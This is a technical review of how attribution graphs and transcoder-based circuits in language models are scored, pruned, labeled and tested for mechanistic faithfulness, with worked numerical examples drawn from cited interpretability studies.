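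The labels support a believable account of how the model chooses the verb. One group of features detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verb forms. Another detects the boundary of the relative clause and helps carry the subject's number to the end of it. But the circuit that Marks and colleagues labeled and describe in detail does the task badly, and it is not one of the small circuits that recovered most of the performance in the same study. Its 86 nodes also include error nodes, which have no label.

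Arora and colleagues similarly cut 257 neurons to 23 for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The 257 were the neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. The 23 they picked fall into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

Arora and colleagues picked neurons with meaningful descriptions, so an influential neuron with a confusing description drops out while a weaker one with a clear description stays. They tested the groups by scaling their activations up or down, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", five of the six. This is good evidence that most of the chosen neurons matter, but it doesn't show how much of the answer depends on the other 234. Neuron circuits have no error terms, but most of the computation can still be unlabeled.

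### Pruning by cumulative influence

Ameisen and colleagues shrink their graphs with a fixed procedure before anyone starts reading:

1. Compute each node's influence on the output.
2. Sort the nodes from most to least influential.
3. Keep nodes from the top of the list until their influences add up to a chosen share of the total, 80% by default.
4. Recalculate the normalized edges and the influences in the smaller graph.
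5. Score each edge by its normalized weight times the influence of the node it feeds into, and keep the strongest edges until they make up 98% of the total.

Suppose six nodes have influences of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 2.0. With an 80% threshold, the procedure keeps the first three, which add up to 1.6. Because influences overlap, keeping 80% of the total does not necessarily explain 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the influence lost, and that they chose the values by hand.

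To measure the loss from pruning, they recalculate the replacement and completeness scores with the pruned nodes counted as errors. They report these scores for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", where the model completes the acronym with the token "SG".

| Share of total influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
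| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the circuit from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, whereas cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. The second cut removes only 28 nodes, compared with 99 in the first, so completeness falls on average about ten times as much per node removed.

At the default setting, 30% of the input to a typical node comes from errors or pruned nodes. In the largest graph in the table, the figure is only 13%, so probably more than half of the 30% comes from pruned nodes. Most of those are presumably features, which someone could have examined. The completeness score of a pruned graph therefore depends on how much researchers were willing to read as well as on how good the transcoders are.

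The default pruning setting typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Supernodes and the diagrams people see

The published diagrams are much smaller than the pruned graphs because Ameisen and colleagues merge features with similar roles into supernodes. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode.

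The researchers group features by hand. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They also tried clustering features automatically, by the vectors the features write or by their connections, but none of these methods produced all the groupings they needed.

The edge between two supernodes is the average share of input that features in the target group get from the source group, with each feature weighted by the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose a target group has two features. The first gets 60% of its input from the source group and none from its own group. The second gets 10% from the source group and 80% from the first feature. The edge is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.52, whereas a plain average would be 0.35. The weighting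 keeps features that get most of their input from their own group from making the connection look weak.

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" parts of the graph, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. A low score would then partly measure how much the researchers had decided not to draw. They also do not try to quantify whether the groups are coherent, and leave readers to judge that.

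The reason is fair, but it leaves readers unable to tell a feature that the researchers understood and found dull from one that they couldn't interpret. Putting all the dull features into a single supernode would solve this while keeping the diagram simple, and the score could count them as labeled. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead comparing a family of prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. Li and Subramani's results for the name task are a reason for caution here. Ablating the features that most examples shared did not reduce the model's accuracy, so features common to a family of prompts may be less necessary than they seem.

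### Scores for a chosen subgraph

Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, calculates both graph scores for the features a user selects. Birardi and Paulo define these scores to count only influence through grouped features, so they treat an ungrouped feature like an error node.

Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from a feature f, 30% from a feature g and 20% from an error node, and both features get 80% of their input from tokens and 20% from errors. The replacement score of the full graph is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a researcher labels only f, the score of the subgraph is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The difference, 0.24, is the share that depends on the unlabeled feature g.

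| Part of the influence on the output | Share |
|---|---|
| Through labeled features only | 0.40 |
| Through an unlabeled feature | 0.24 |
| From error nodes | 0.36 |

In a longer graph, a path counts as labeled only if every feature on it has a label, so one unlabeled feature in the middle removes the path's whole contribution from the score.

Completeness is again higher. In the example it is 0.80 for the full graph and (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.60 for the subgraph, so labeling one of the two features appears to explain 60% of the graph.

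Birardi and Paulo report the scores of two subgraphs for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 completes with "Austin". A person chose the features for one, which is public on Neuronpedia, and Birardi and Paulo's automatic method chose the features for the other.

| Subgraph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
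| Grouped automatically | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

In the hand-made subgraph, 70% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes or depends on unlabeled features. The automatic method lowers this to 47% but uses 437 more features. On average, each of the 21 features chosen by hand contributes about 27 times as much to the replacement score as each additional feature.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

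The automatic method, probe prompting, starts from the features that account for 95% of a graph's total influence, which is 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short test sentences about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program then measures how active each feature is on every word of these sentences and applies fixed rules to the results.

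A feature that is always most active on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". A feature in layer 7 or later that is most active on small words such as "is" or "the" gets a label for the word that follows. On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature in layer 20 looks like a feature for "is", because it is active on that word. On the test sentences it is active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so its label becomes "Say (capital)".

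The rules place 458 of the 1,182 features in the eight supernodes. The other 724, or 61%, belong to none. The method excludes a feature if its role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the test sentences.

Birardi and Paulo test the labels by using them to change the model's answer. For a prompt about Fort Wayne, Indiana, they suppress the features labeled as Indiana's state and capital and amplify the corresponding features from a prompt about Minnesota. The model's answer changes from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They count a swap as successful if the new answer appears in the model's generated text. They tested four kinds of question and used two controls. One control uses random features from outside the supernodes, with the same number in each layer. The other adds the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, until their total influence matches that of the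 labeled ones.

| Question | Pairs | Labeled features | Random features | Features with matched influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The success rates for the labeled features are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of labels worked, and they searched for a good strength when the default failed. They gave the random control only three tries, with the same search over strengths. When they used all the labels at the default strength, the success rate for state capitals was about 31%. This is still far above either control, so the labels do contain information about what the features do.

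The control most relevant to the question of labels uses features with as much influence as the labeled ones. These features almost never produce the intended answer, so a feature's influence is a poor guide to what it does.

Birardi and Paulo also compared the two subgraphs for the Dallas prompt by starting from 49 other states and trying to change each answer to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic labels and 38 with the handmade labels, although each swap amplified an average of 96.5 features with the automatic labels and only 4 with the handmade ones. The additional 437 features raised the replacement score from 0.30 to 0.53 but barely improved the results of this test.

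Shuffling the hand-made labels among the same features reduced the number of successes from 38 to 0. The labels do not affect the replacement and completeness scores, which depend only on which features are in the subgraph and how they are connected.

The study covers only one small model and English questions that require two facts in a row. Birardi and Paulo also refined the rules on a few trial graphs, and they have no other grouping method to compare against.

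### Descriptions written by a language model

*ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers as the neuron study of Arora and colleagues, automates the steps they did by hand in that study. It traces neuron circuits in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, groups the neurons into supernodes, and describes each supernode by the inputs that drive it and the outputs it contributes to. Claude Opus 4.6 then turns these descriptions into a short summary. The test cases include the state-capital questions and prompts that elicit harmful medical advice.

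Describing inputs and outputs separately should prevent some misreadings, such as mistaking a feature that promotes "capital" for one that detects "is". But the method still drops neurons below a 0.5% threshold before describing the rest, as the earlier study did. If 100 neurons in one layer each carried 0.4% of the output, they would together carry 40%, but the circuit would include none of them.

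The labeled share is also a weaker measure of understanding when descriptions are automatic. A label written by hand usually means that someone looked at the feature and found it understandable. A program can describe every group of features it finds, so the labeled share can approach the whole of the pruned graph without any gain in understanding. The accuracy of the descriptions then matters more than their number. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

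### Labels that are too coarse

Ameisen and colleagues count the gap between their labels and what the features represent as another major source of error, alongside the error nodes. They say their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. They could show this best with addition, because they could run Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see where each feature was active.

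One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59. In ordinary text, a number ending in 5 tends to follow such a pair, so from the text examples alone the researchers thought the feature represented sums that end in 5. That label covers ten of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, including 2 + 3 and 7 + 8, while the correct label covers only one or two of these, depending on whether the order matters.

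The wrong label also hides a step in the computation, because the graph would seem to show the model finding the last digit in one step. A feature that takes its input directly from the digits adds up a contribution from each one, so its inputs for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 have the same total as its inputs for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. If the feature is active on the first two sums, it must be active on at least one of the last two, which end in 4 and 6. It therefore can't be active on all the sums that end in 5 and no others. The model first needs features for particular pairs of digits, which later features combine.

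An intervention might not reveal that a label is wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of the features for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. We would expect this under either label, since both connect the feature to the last digit of this sum.

Addition is an unusually easy case, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse where features differ by degree, as the many features related to refusal do. They found a similar problem with features that promote a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so the label "say 'during'" is too broad for any single feature. Grouping several such features into a supernode makes the diagram correct for one prompt but doesn't show which of them will be active on another prompt.

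A feature can also have a label that fits it poorly. In one graph, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers keep a feature like this when one of its meanings fits the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining a single answer, but the label would be misleading anywhere else.

Some failed swaps in the experiments of Birardi and Paulo probably have the same cause. Amplifying the features labeled "Kansas" made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features seem to represent cities in Kansas generally. Amplifying the features labeled as the company Oculus was meant to make the model name the company's founder, but it produced "Rift", the name of its product.

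None of these mistakes lowers a subgraph score, because the score counts all of a feature's influence once the feature is in a supernode. The labeled share is therefore an upper bound on how much of the output the labels explain. In the Dallas graph, the automatic labels could explain at most 0.53 of the output, and only if every label described its feature accurately enough to follow each step.

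This bound covers only the published labels. The researchers may understand features that they left out as boring, and they can sometimes guess an unlabeled feature's role from its connections. A stricter score could count a feature as labeled only if its description predicts its activation on new text. Arora and colleagues use neuron descriptions chosen by a similar test, in which a second model predicts a neuron's activations from each of 20 candidate descriptions and the description with the most accurate predictions is kept. The best of the 20 can still be poor, so a stricter score would also need a minimum accuracy.

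## What a low error share does not show

Even an attribution graph with accurate labels and few error nodes describes the replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. The local replacement model matches the original on the prompt because researchers add back whatever the transcoders miss, so it would match no matter what the transcoders computed. The replacement and completeness scores measure how much influence comes from these additions, but they are little evidence of whether the features reach the answer by the same steps as the original neurons.

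Ameisen and colleagues call this second property mechanistic faithfulness, which differs from the faithfulness ratio used for circuits. They point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's, and would then fail on unusual inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that no one has bounded how much the transcoder's approximation error distorts the attributions.

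### A memorized shortcut

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a one-layer model that outputs the absolute value of each input. The model needs two neurons per input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on p and writes p to the output, and the ordinary features for the first three inputs stopped activating on p. The original model does not treat p specially, but the sparsity penalty favors the extra feature because the transcoder then needs only one active feature on p instead of three.

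Suppose the extra feature computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and writes the result to each of the first three outputs. On p it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On (1, 1, 0.5) the feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the model gives (1, 1, 0.5). A graph for p would have almost no error and one easily labeled feature, but it would misrepresent how the model computes the answer.

As a remedy, Olah suggests penalizing differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the model, the first output depends only on the first input, but the shortcut makes it depend equally on all three. The penalty removed the shortcut in the toy model, though the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect an exact match between the Jacobians to be desirable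 in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

Researchers sometimes treat a good match in outputs as evidence about the circuits, but a transcoder that had learned shortcuts could also produce a good match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one kind of circuit is absent from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It rules out poor transcoders as the explanation because the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 98.7% of the time.

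The replacement score can also rise without the transcoders imitating the MLPs more closely. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and the design with the worst reconstruction has the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this to that design having more active features per token (452, compared with 360 for the best design), which gives influence more paths through features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs about as well as some replacements made from the most active neurons plus a learned correction, but they change the model's predictions substantially more than any of the neuron versions do.

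### What perturbation tests measure

A more direct check is to change something inside the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

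They also ablated the earlier feature in each pair and compared the relative change in the later feature's activation with the earlier feature's influence on it. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

A third test of the local replacement model as a whole made the same change at one token position in that model and the original model, for example by altering an earlier feature, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the squared error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the change. At this point the replacement model therefore gets the size of the change roughly right, and most of the discrepancy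 is in its direction.

The discrepancies grow over later layers, as the direction gets gradually worse and the size can end up far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model has no normalization that responds to the change.

Dictionaries with better graph scores did not do better on this test. Adding features raises the replacement score, but the largest dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change and much worse at predicting its size many layers later. CLTs have much higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, but the two had similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, although the error of the largest ones then grew slightly faster.

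Some of the agreement in such tests is also close to automatic. Suppose feature A has an edge of 0.9 to feature B, whose input is 3.0. Researchers ablate A by subtracting its output while holding the attention patterns fixed. B's input then falls to 2.1, because B reads the result through the same fixed weights that define the edge. This drop is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where B reads its input, and nearly guaranteed otherwise, so it is no evidence that the original model uses B.

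When B's input falls, the informative test is whether C and the output also fall as the graph predicts, because the original model's own MLPs compute the later layers and may behave differently. The correlation of 0.72 probably mixes these later effects with direct ones, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict effects several steps away.

The interventions in the case studies are even coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a whole supernode, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. They often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, and that predictions many layers away are much worse.

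### Rewarded for skipping steps

A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's input, so it can diverge from the model only within one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom because an early feature can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective encourages CLTs to use this freedom to skip steps in the model's computation.

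The argument starts from a two-layer model with hand-set weights, so its mechanism is known. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer has four neurons such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. Their sum is the number of conditions met. The second layer has one neuron, which subtracts 1 from this sum and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

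Per-layer transcoders and a CLT both reconstructed this model perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps of the calculation, with second-layer features that read the intermediate results. The CLT turned the calculation into a lookup table, with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the conditions had failed.

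Neither kind of transcoder leaves any error, so graphs from both would have replacement and completeness scores of 1. Erasing the intermediate results between the layers would distinguish them. When both conditions hold, this lowers the original model's output from 1 to 0, but the CLT still predicts 1 because its first-layer features have already written the answer.

The incentive comes from how training measures sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each feature by

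tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its output vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. With c and a equal to 1, its penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. Four features that each write to one layer cost 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05. Training therefore favors an early feature that does everything, provided that it can predict what the later layers will write. Other CLTs simply limit the number of active features, and for them the extra output vectors are free.

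A lookup table would presumably need far more features than a step-by-step calculation, which should limit the problem in real models. The toy model has only 16 inputs, and the researchers accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for a language model, so they looked for signs of skipping in real models. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the top output came from the first two layers.

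Skipping would produce this pattern, but so would a CLT that correctly merges a feature the model repeats from layer to layer. The Copenhagen example is ambiguous in the same way. If the original model also has the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features from the per-layer graph, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If the chain only amplifies information that is already there, the CLT has mostly made the graph easier to read.

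The clearest case in a real model is the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, where the prediction seems to come almost directly from the input tokens. The per-layer graph therefore suggests general grammar with some memorization added, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorization. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, though the suppression results make this less likely.

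Readers of an early online version raised several objections:

- One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives a different answer from the model, since an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers liked the test but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement. Two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods.
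- Another pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and asked whether skipping a step matters in that case. The researchers replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how this particular model solves the task.
- The same reader thought the license example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers believe the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic, and said they were working on more cases.

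The first objection applies to the toy, for example when a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The first layer gives 3, and the second gives 3 − 1 = 2, although the second condition fails. A lookup table learned from the 16 ordinary inputs would not necessarily reproduce this result.

The researchers' preferred fix is to penalize the length of each layer's output vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is 4 instead of 2. One commenter tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The report is informal, but it suggests that the penalty's geometry may not be the only cause.

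Another check is to use a task whose mechanism researchers already know. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire found CLT features related to larger numbers, but their effects looked different. One of the most influential promotes 62 even if the war began in 1790, and another is active only for starting years from 06 to 14. The analysis looked at each feature separately, so together they might still produce the same behavior, but a reader of the graph would describe a different mechanism from the one already known.

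### Why the model attended where it did

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt leaves out the step that finds the right name. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which such omissions make their graphs "essentially useless".

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph mainly shows that the answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature active on the text after "(B)". It does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Interventions showed that three features that seem to mark correct answers are crucial, but they affect the answer through attention, which the graph does not explain.

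This gap does not lower the graph scores. A graph with a single edge from the token "B" to the output would have a replacement score of 1. The perturbation tests do not cover the gap either, because the researchers hold attention patterns fixed in both models. Hanna and Ameisen also freeze the patterns in their 2026 study.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this step. An attention head scores each earlier token by combining a vector from the current position (the query) with one from the earlier token (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. Suppose a feature for "answer a multiple-choice question" has an activation of 2 at the current position, and a "correct answer" feature has one of 1.5 at one of the options.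 If the head's weight for this pair is 0.8, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to that option's score.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. In the Sally example, the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names.

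The method explains a head's attention score for each token, but the attention pattern depends on how each score compares with the others, and researchers still have to look by hand for the important competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues also could not trace how the model recognized 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Dictionaries for attention

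Transcoder graphs make it hard to tell which attention head carried an edge, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues considered adding features for attention, either by replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder or by training SAEs on their outputs. With both methods, errors accumulated across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs. They instead used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This reduced the errors, but the effects through MLPs were no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

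They do not report replacement scores for these graphs, and such scores would be hard to compare with the earlier ones because every path now passes through a dictionary at each layer. If 5% of the input to each node came from errors, completeness would be 0.95, but the replacement score over 18 layers would be 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40, lower than the 0.61 for the CLT graph of the telephone prompt. A graph that explains more of the computation can easily have a lower replacement score.

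*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes earlier attempts at Anthropic to interpret attention. The team first tried to train a wide attention layer with simple heads to imitate an original layer. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the training problems. Adding SAEs for attention outputs to CLT graphs showed where attention acted, but this was only "moderately useful" because the new features were often similar to those already in the graph or easy to guess from them. These SAEs also can't explain why a head attends to a token.

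*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) tests attention replacements on a smaller model, replacing both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer with sparse models. It recovers the known circuit for continuing a repeated pattern, but the transformer was too limited to show more interesting behavior.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, then builds CLT graphs. Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90% of the attribution. These graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may do the task differently from the original.

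Two other lines of work explain attention without replacing it. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable parts. Neither changes the graph scores, which could reflect such results only if they had a rule for counting influence on attention patterns.

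### Features whose silence matters

Attribution graphs contain only active features, but a model may give an answer because some feature stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for well-known people and things suppress the "can't answer" features, which promote refusal. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because the "can't answer" features are off, while they stay on for the invented name Michael Batkin.

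Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 3 from the question and −4 from the features for Michael Jordan. Its total is −1, so it is inactive, and the graph leaves out both the feature and the edges that switched it off. If half of the −4 came from an error node instead, the replacement score would not change, even though the model's decision to answer depended partly on computation that the features don't explain.

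Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but otherwise they have to search among tens of millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with known and unknown names and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation. Averaging over many prompts does not solve this problem, because one way to remove meaningless connections is to keep only those between features that are active together. If one feature always switches another off, they are never active together and their connection is removed.
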